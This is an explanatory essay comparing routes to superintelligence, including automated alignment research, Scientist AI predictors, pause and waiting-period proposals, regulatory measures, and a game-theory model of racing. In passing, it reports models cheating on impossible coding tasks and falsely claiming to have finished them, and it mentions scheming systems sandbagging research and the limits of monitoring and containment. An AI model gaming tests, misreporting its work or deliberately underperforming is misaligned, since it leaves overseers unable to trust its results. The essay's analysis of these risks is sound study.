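- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for.
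- Agents with the same training are likely to repeat each other's errors.
- They produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.
- Work on a superintelligence may eventually rely on arguments that no person can follow.

Current models make relevant mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 per cent of attempts at impossible coding tasks, while GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such tasks in 29 per cent of samples. Researchers caught these cases, which is encouraging, but they had chosen tasks they knew could not be completed honestly. Nobody has a similar known answer to check against when judging whether a superintelligence is safe.

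In most sciences, later work corrects earlier errors, as when experiments and a better theory overturned the widespread nineteenth-century belief that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers might not get this chance, because a mistaken assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone found the error. Such a release is much more likely if the takeoff is fast or one system gets far ahead.

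Flaws can also pass from one generation of AI to the next through the measures used to evaluate research. People currently choose most of the measures on which AI agents try to improve their results. If agents start to design their own measures, a flaw in one will affect all the research that relies on it, including research on later generations.

The plan's supporters hope to limit the problem by making each generation only slightly more capable than the last. Each assessment should then be easier, but there will be more of them. Suppose one large jump has an 80 per cent chance of being assessed correctly. Ten smaller jumps improve the odds only if each has more than a 97.8 per cent chance of being assessed correctly, because 0.978¹⁰ is about 0.8.

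### How much of the work can developers safely hand over?

Some alignment work is much easier to check. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude agents a clear score to improve in the experiment on supervising strong models with weak ones. In later work, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public tests for problems such as deception and flattery. In reply to Bowkis and colleagues, Anthropic argued that this sort of research is comparatively safe to automate because an objective test, rather than a fallible human judge, determines whether a method works.

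That is a good reason to automate the research, though it leaves open whether the tests measure the right thing. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten problems and acknowledges that its tests are only a rough guide to how models behave in real use. It does not check whether the improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks, and it checks for loss of ability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions. The 28 people in the human comparison group each had at least a year's experience in AI safety and a paper on the relevant problem, but researchers at leading companies might have done better with more time and resources.

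*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) makes a similar distinction. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary biology, physics or computer science, where people have a decent record of evaluating results. If AI can do those sciences well, he is fairly optimistic that it can do this kind of alignment research too, unless scheming systems deliberately do it badly. He is less optimistic about alignment research that is harder to evaluate.

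In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) objects to handing all alignment research over to AI. If people build an AI that does all future alignment research, building it is their last piece of alignment work, and they have to get it right. He thinks such a system would be better than nothing if self-improvement went ahead anyway, but that relying on it would be a desperate gamble.

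Both sides could therefore accept that AI should run experiments with clear measures of success. They disagree about the judgements that connect those experiments to a decision to release a more capable system. Bowkis and colleagues suggest training agents on similar tasks with known answers, or breaking a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can check. Neither solution is ready. The smaller judgements may still be difficult, and existing methods don't cover how to combine them when they share assumptions.

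The problem is most urgent in a laboratory where AI does most of the research and new generations of AI follow each other quickly. Emulated researchers would at least make mistakes that are more familiar to people and give arguments people could usually follow, though copies of one person would tend to make the same mistakes. If people continued to do most of the work of building AI, they would keep more of the expertise needed to find problems.

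### A working group that could not agree on its conditions

People who expect different outcomes can also disagree about which safety measures to require. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group had to decide when it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement, and its leader wanted a list of specific, achievable conditions. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list.

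The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions over two sessions. These ranged from fairly concrete ones, such as reducing weaknesses in computer security, to much more ambitious ones, such as deeply understanding how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity. One condition, which Conitzer doesn't think was a joke, was that the resulting AI must not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes.

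Part of the trouble was the term itself. The members had to ask whether self-improvement counts as recursive if people still do some of the steps or approve each one. But Conitzer thinks the deeper reason was that they were imagining different results. The process might fizzle out. If it took off, he distinguishes three levels of outcome:

1. The AI is a much stronger version of today's systems. It proves theorems and hacks computers far more easily, but affects the physical world mainly through existing connections.
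2. The AI acts in the physical world more directly, perhaps by running robot factories and building new ones. People can still understand its reasoning.
3. The AI thinks in concepts that people cannot grasp. Conitzer compares asking people for feedback on its decisions to asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey.

Much of the disagreement comes from people expecting different levels. Someone who expects the first can sensibly make better computer security a condition, including in automated laboratories. Someone who expects the second also has to worry about who controls factories and robots, but can still hope to monitor the AI's reasoning. At the third level, monitoring and human feedback would be of very little use, so people would have to rely mainly on the motives the system had before reaching it.

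Conitzer doesn't know of any good argument for expecting one level rather than another, or of anyone who has worked out what determines the level. The route probably matters, because an emulation would start with human concepts and so might remain understandable for longer than a trained network that had developed its own. But repeated upgrades could take even an emulation to the third level. He wants people to have a clear way to think about these outcomes before anyone starts recursive self-improvement.

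### Methods and routes compared

The table compares four routes. The first is a single program that rewrites itself within days. The second is a laboratory where AI does most of the research over months or years. The third is the gradual upgrading of emulated people, and the fourth is an open market of services and agents. Enhanced humans mostly fit the third route, except that nobody can copy them or restore an earlier version of them.

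| Method | Self-rewriting program | Automated laboratory | Emulated people | Market of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Possible if ready beforehand | Possible, but slows the research | Possible, but morally doubtful | Hardly possible |
| Augmentation | No | Only by building on a trusted model | Yes, if upgrades preserve motives | No |
| Direct specification | Possible, but hard to get right | Through instructions and training | Through instructions that a person could reject | For single agents, not the whole market |
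| Domesticity | Risky, since one error may be final | Suits narrow tools better than general researchers | Poor fit, since people have wide interests | Good for bounded services |
| Indirect normativity | Must work the first time | People can check early results | Possible, using human judgement | No single system to apply it to |
| Learning from mistakes | Almost no time | Yes, while faults remain visible | Yes, if upgrades are slow | Yes, but faults may be hard to trace |
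| Mutual checks | No comparable system | Weak between copies, better between companies | Better between different people than copies | Yes, if agents differ and do not collude |
| Automated alignment research | The program would have to judge its own successors | Useful, but errors can pass on | Easier for people to follow | Useful for agents, harder for the market |

These are judgements about typical cases, and changing one feature can change an entry. For example, if emulation arrived when computers were already plentiful, upgrades might follow each other too fast for people to learn from mistakes. A laboratory could also come to resemble the self-rewriting program if AI took over the remaining research and each generation took days instead of months.

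### What holds on every route

On all four routes, builders need a control method in place before the system is able to defeat it. They can't assume that a system that behaved well when it was weaker will keep doing so, even if it began as a decent human being. A second safeguard helps only if it can work when the first one fails.

Capability control is also unlikely to be enough on any route. *Superintelligence 13* points out that boxes, tripwires and deliberate weakening mostly gain time, since someone less careful may build an unrestricted system. That time could be valuable, and a restricted AI might help people reach a safer position. But if people want to use the full abilities of a system they can no longer restrain, its motives have to be acceptable, whichever route produced it.

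## Can choosing the route be a way of controlling the result?

If some routes to superintelligence are easier to control than others, people could try to influence which one the world takes. In 2002 Bostrom proposed a general strategy of this kind, which he called differential technological development. Under this strategy, governments and funders would delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones.

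The strategy is mainly about the order in which technologies are developed. Bostrom doubts that anyone can hold back an important technology for ever while science continues, so in *Superintelligence* he asks which inventions should come first. Ord, who has also endorsed the idea, adds that it may be possible to develop protections faster even when stopping a risky technology is too difficult. Some protections are useful on any route. Better computer security, for example, blocks one of the later conditions in Luuk's chain whatever kind of AI is trying to break in.

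But the same work often advances both safety and capability, since an AI system that can do alignment research can usually help to build a more capable AI too. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments favour safety work through tax incentives, prizes and grants of computing power. These measures would change how fast each kind of work goes, but not the route to superintelligence.

### Emulation first or AI first?

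Bostrom's most detailed example is whether whole brain emulation should come before AI. He considers three possible advantages: people might understand emulations better than they would an artificial mind, emulations might inherit human motives, and the takeoff might be slower. But he thinks even a slower takeoff has a drawback, because it makes a world of many competing powers more likely.

Even if emulation came first, somebody would probably build advanced AI later, perhaps using emulated researchers, so the world would go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Suppose, with invented figures, that going straight to AI carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe and the transition to emulation carries 10 per cent. Developing emulation first would then be safer only if it cut the risk of the later AI transition below about 22 per cent, since 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.22 is roughly 0.30. That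 is possible, because fast emulated researchers could do many years of safety work before AI arrived.

Bostrom also worries that funding emulation might lead to brain-like AI instead, because researchers scanning brains could learn enough about how brains work to build it long before they could copy a whole person. Such a system might combine copied pieces of brain circuitry that nobody fully understood, but lack the full set of human motives that makes emulation attractive. It could be harder to understand than either a faithful emulation or an AI that engineers designed from clear principles.

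The figures above can be extended to include this possibility. Suppose the emulation era would halve the later AI risk to 15 per cent, and brain-like AI carries a 40 per cent risk. The total risk if emulation comes first is then 23.5 per cent, and promoting emulation research lowers the overall risk only if real emulation arrives first at least 61 per cent of the time. Bostrom concludes that promoting emulation research makes most sense for someone who is very pessimistic about controlling AI, is not too worried about brain-like AI or a second transition, and expects the two technologies to arrive at about the same time anyway.

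That last condition no longer looks plausible. AI already does much of the work in leading laboratories, while the largest detailed map of mammalian brain tissue covers about a cubic millimetre of a mouse. Developing emulation first would probably require holding AI back for decades, and anyone able to do that would already have solved much of the political problem. Bostrom's fear of brain-like AI is also now a somewhat weaker argument against emulation research, because developers have built systems whose inner workings nobody designed, and they did so without copying the brain.

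### A predictor instead of an agent

Developers could also stay on the AI route but build a different kind of system. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world without trying to change it. They describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, and they want to keep only the intelligence. One part of the system would generate theories that could explain the data. Another would answer questions using those theories, weighted by their probability.

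The training data would separate what people say from what is true. Suppose someone writes on a website that a drug cures migraine. A language model learns to produce similar sentences. Scientist AI would record as a fact that the author made this claim, and estimate the probability that it is true. The evidence, the author's honesty and the author's financial interests are all possible explanations for the claim. The system could therefore learn a lot about how people lie and scheme without learning to imitate them.

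*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds the requirement that nothing in training may reward a predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. This also rules out releasing two versions and choosing the one that leads to better results. Developers can still record those results and use them as ordinary data in a later training run. When the predictor is in use, a separate check estimates how much harm an answer would cause and withholds the answer if the estimate is too high.

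They then prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

They define R by grouping possible predictors according to how well each meets the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because a serious plot would need many false reassurances that all fit together, and C to be small because training never rewards the plot.

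The proof usefully identifies what has to be true, but the safety of a real system depends on whether C and R are actually small. The guarantee also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, agents that people build around the predictor, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The step that turns ordinary text into suitable training data exists only as a list of requirements.

Even a predictor with no goals can influence events. If it announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. A forecast that the bank was safe might have been just as accurate. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes reporting a set of answers in such cases, so that the system doesn't choose which forecast comes true. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. That removes the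 influence but makes the answer less useful to someone who intends to act on it.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the more practical objection that the best answer to a question such as how to cure cancer might include building an agent to do it. The same critic thinks that science goes better when the system actively seeks information. Bengio's design does include a way to propose experiments, by estimating which would most reduce uncertainty about which theory is right, and people would run them after a safety check. This could work well in a hospital laboratory, but it would be slow in a race to automate AI research.

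Competitors may also build agents anyway, because customers want AI that does work for them. Bengio answered this objection in an April 2026 interview with Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that in the short term, companies could use the predictor to check the actions their existing agents propose and block any that seem too likely to cause harm. Later, developers could build an honest agent by asking the predictor which action would probably achieve the user's goal safely.

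The first answer is stronger because it doesn't require the world to give up agents. But a guardrail protects people only from agents whose owners install it. An owner who wanted an unguarded agent could build one from the predictor by asking it how to reach a goal, following the advice, reporting the result and asking again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say that preventing it will take security measures and laws. Bengio thinks similar mathematics can show that the honest agent is safe, but the 2026 proof doesn't cover that agent.

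Time is also short, and Bengio's organisation, LawZero, had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, far less than the billions it would cost to train a frontier model from scratch. His most urgent request therefore concerned the existing route. He asked companies not to let AI systems they don't trust design the next generation.

### Slowing the automated laboratory

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from having a way to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI work. It expected to slow or pause its own work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A meaningful pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

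Verification is the hardest part of an agreement to pause. Countries have inspected each other's missiles, but a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and its equipment has many ordinary uses. Whoever cheats could also take the lead while the others wait. Anthropic thought that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in the lead.

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the call was genuine and gave a slowdown "zero chance", naming Elon Musk as someone who would never agree. But in September, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for companies to slow the growth of capabilities, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima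 geração de IA* (2026). Their support weakens Giansiracusa's prediction but doesn't refute it, because backing a slowdown publicly is much easier than slowing down.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller-scale research continued. He still considered a general halt unworkable and undesirable. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making its successors more capable. Amodei suggested that a law requiring such a wait should start at 60 to 90 days.

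A compulsory wait sets a minimum for Ord's generation time. If every other step became instantaneous, a 14-day wait would still limit developers to about 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait to six and a 90-day wait to four. If each generation were twice as capable as the last, capability could grow about 67 million-fold in a year under the 14-day rule, 64-fold under the 60-day rule and 16-fold under the 90-day rule. Generations today take much longer than the wait, so 14 days is only a mild limit. The longer waits would seriously limit a fast takeoff, but not the size of each jump in capability.

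Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training begins. It still accepts that there was some delay, because the company had already told investors about one of more than a month in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, because it exempts work on alignment and security, and Anthropic decides which work counts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that when Anthropic races to superintelligence to set a good example, it encourages others to race too.

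Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, propose that governments do more of the checking. Companies would report how much of their research AI does and how fast their algorithms improve. Independent evaluators could test models before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies, much as resident inspectors do at American nuclear power stations. Governments could limit how much capabilities rise in a given period, and prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres. A government could also abuse these powers, for instance by slowing every company except its favourite.

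### What would a regulator have to measure?

A limit on how much AI may improve in a given period needs a scale on which each step means the same improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no such scale. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 100, 110 and 120 on one index, and 100, 105 and 120 on another that spaces the same tasks differently. A limit of 12 points a year would allow all three models under the first index but forbid the third model under the second index.

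The choice of measure is already a practical problem. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, so a regulator who had chosen the fourth might have seen no reason to act. Measures that show acceleration can also differ on its size. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90 per cent acceleration in April 2024 on Epoch's own index and a 40 per cent acceleration in October 2024 on METR's measure of task length.

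Regulators could avoid the problem of scale by measuring things with clearer units, such as days, money or computing power. But each rule works best if superintelligence arrives in a particular way:

| Rule | What a regulator has to measure | The route it assumes | What could escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on automation | AI's share of research, and spending on staff, experiments and AI labour | A few known laboratories | Progress spread across many small developers |
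| Waiting period | When each model is finished and what staff use it for | Separate generations | Continual small upgrades to one model or its tools |
| Limit on growth per period | Scores on a common scale | A series of models that can take the same tests | A network whose ability comes from how its agents divide the work |
| Oversight of data centres | The size and purpose of computing jobs | Large, concentrated computing | Methods efficient enough to run on scattered machines |
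| Cap on how far AI may exceed people | The gap between AI and human ability | A takeoff slow enough to stop partway | A system that passes the cap between two tests |

OpenAI proposed the cap, which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes as a flexible limit on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. This limit would be especially hard to apply because examiners would need to grade answers in fields where the system knew more than they did.

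Counting new chips would be easier than monitoring how existing ones are used, but a software intelligence explosion could happen without new chips. To detect one, a regulator would have to know what the existing chips were doing, and a job that trains a better model may look much like one that serves customers. On the emulation route, it would be more useful to track how much brain tissue laboratories can scan and how much computing power one simulated person needs. None of the rules in the table would reliably capture either figure.

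The speed of self-improvement also affects which controls could work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* predicts that self-improvement will shrink the time between innovations from months to seconds. If that is right, inspectors would be useless once self-improvement began, so regulators would have to prevent it from starting. The prediction fits better with a program that edits its own code than with a laboratory whose main training runs take months. For such a laboratory, reports and inspections every few weeks could still be useful.

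### Conitzer's game

Whether a pause would hold also depends on what each side gains by breaking it. Conitzer, whose working group had suggested widely differing conditions for going ahead, models the choice as a game. Two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to press a button that starts recursive self-improvement. Pressing it gives that player a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage r, which both players suffer equally. If the risks add up, two presses cause expected damage of 2r. The table gives player A's results, and player B's mirror them.

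| | B presses | B does not press |
|---|---|---|
| A presses | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| A does not press | −r | 0 |

Whatever B does, A improves its own result by 1 − r if it presses. Both players therefore press when r is below 1, and neither does when r is above 1. Conitzer works through three values:

- If r is 1/4, both press and each ends up with 1/2. They are better off than if nobody had pressed, so there is no dilemma.
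- If r is 3/4, both press and each ends up with −1/2. Both would have preferred 0, but neither can get there alone. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma.
- If r is 3/2, pressing harms even the player who does it, so neither presses.

When the risks add together, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if r is between 1/2 and 1. Someone who thinks self-improvement is extremely dangerous should therefore not call this version a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a selfish player who shared that belief would stop.

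Conitzer then supposes that a second press adds no risk, perhaps because self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, whoever starts it. The damage is then r whether one player presses or both do. If r is 3/2, each player prefers to hold back if the other does. But if the other presses, the damage will happen anyway, and a player gains 1 by pressing too. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, in which the best outcome depends on each player trusting the other to cooperate.

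Conitzer compares AI companies to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but each may think there is no point in abstaining while the other lights them. They could have got into this position by habit, if they had always used tiny candles and now only large ones are on sale. AI companies are similarly used to everyone pushing ahead.

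The truth probably lies between the two versions, as Conitzer says. The next table adds a middle case, in which two presses cause 1.5 times the damage of one press.

| Damage if both press | Both gain by pressing | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Neither presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2r | r below 1/2 | r from 1/2 to 1 | Never | r above 1 |
| 1.5r | r below 2/3 | r from 2/3 to 1 | r from 1 to 2 | r above 2 |
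| r | r below 1 | Never | r above 1 | Never |

The route helps determine which row applies. If two laboratories train similar systems by similar methods, one hidden flaw could ruin both projects, and that case is close to the bottom row. If the main danger is separate accidents, the top row fits better.

The two kinds of game also need different agreements. In a Stag Hunt, reliable verification may be enough, because a player who knows that the other has stopped wants to stop too. Anthropic's promise to pause if others verifiably do so makes sense for a company that sees the situation this way. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who knows that the other has stopped still wants to press, so the agreement needs a penalty larger than the gain from cheating. That gain is 1/4 in the example where r is 3/4 and the risks add up.

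The model leaves out things that could change the result. There is no actual button, though governments could create something like one by defining a clear red line. The players may disagree about r, and one who thinks it is 1/4 will press even with perfect verification. Conitzer also assumes that one player's success does not otherwise help or harm the other. If half of each player's benefit came at the other's expense, as it might in a race for military dominance, the Prisoner's Dilemma in the top row would begin at an r of 1/4 instead of 1/2.

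A safer route could also change the payoffs. Suppose a predictor like Scientist AI gave each player a share s of the benefit without any of the risk. Pressing the button would then add only 1 − s, so in the top row a player would hold back whenever s was greater than 1 − r. If r were 3/4, the predictor would need to supply just over a quarter of the benefit to end the dilemma, even if agents remained much more useful. It would help less in the bottom row, where a player who expects the other to press would still gain 1 − s by pressing too.
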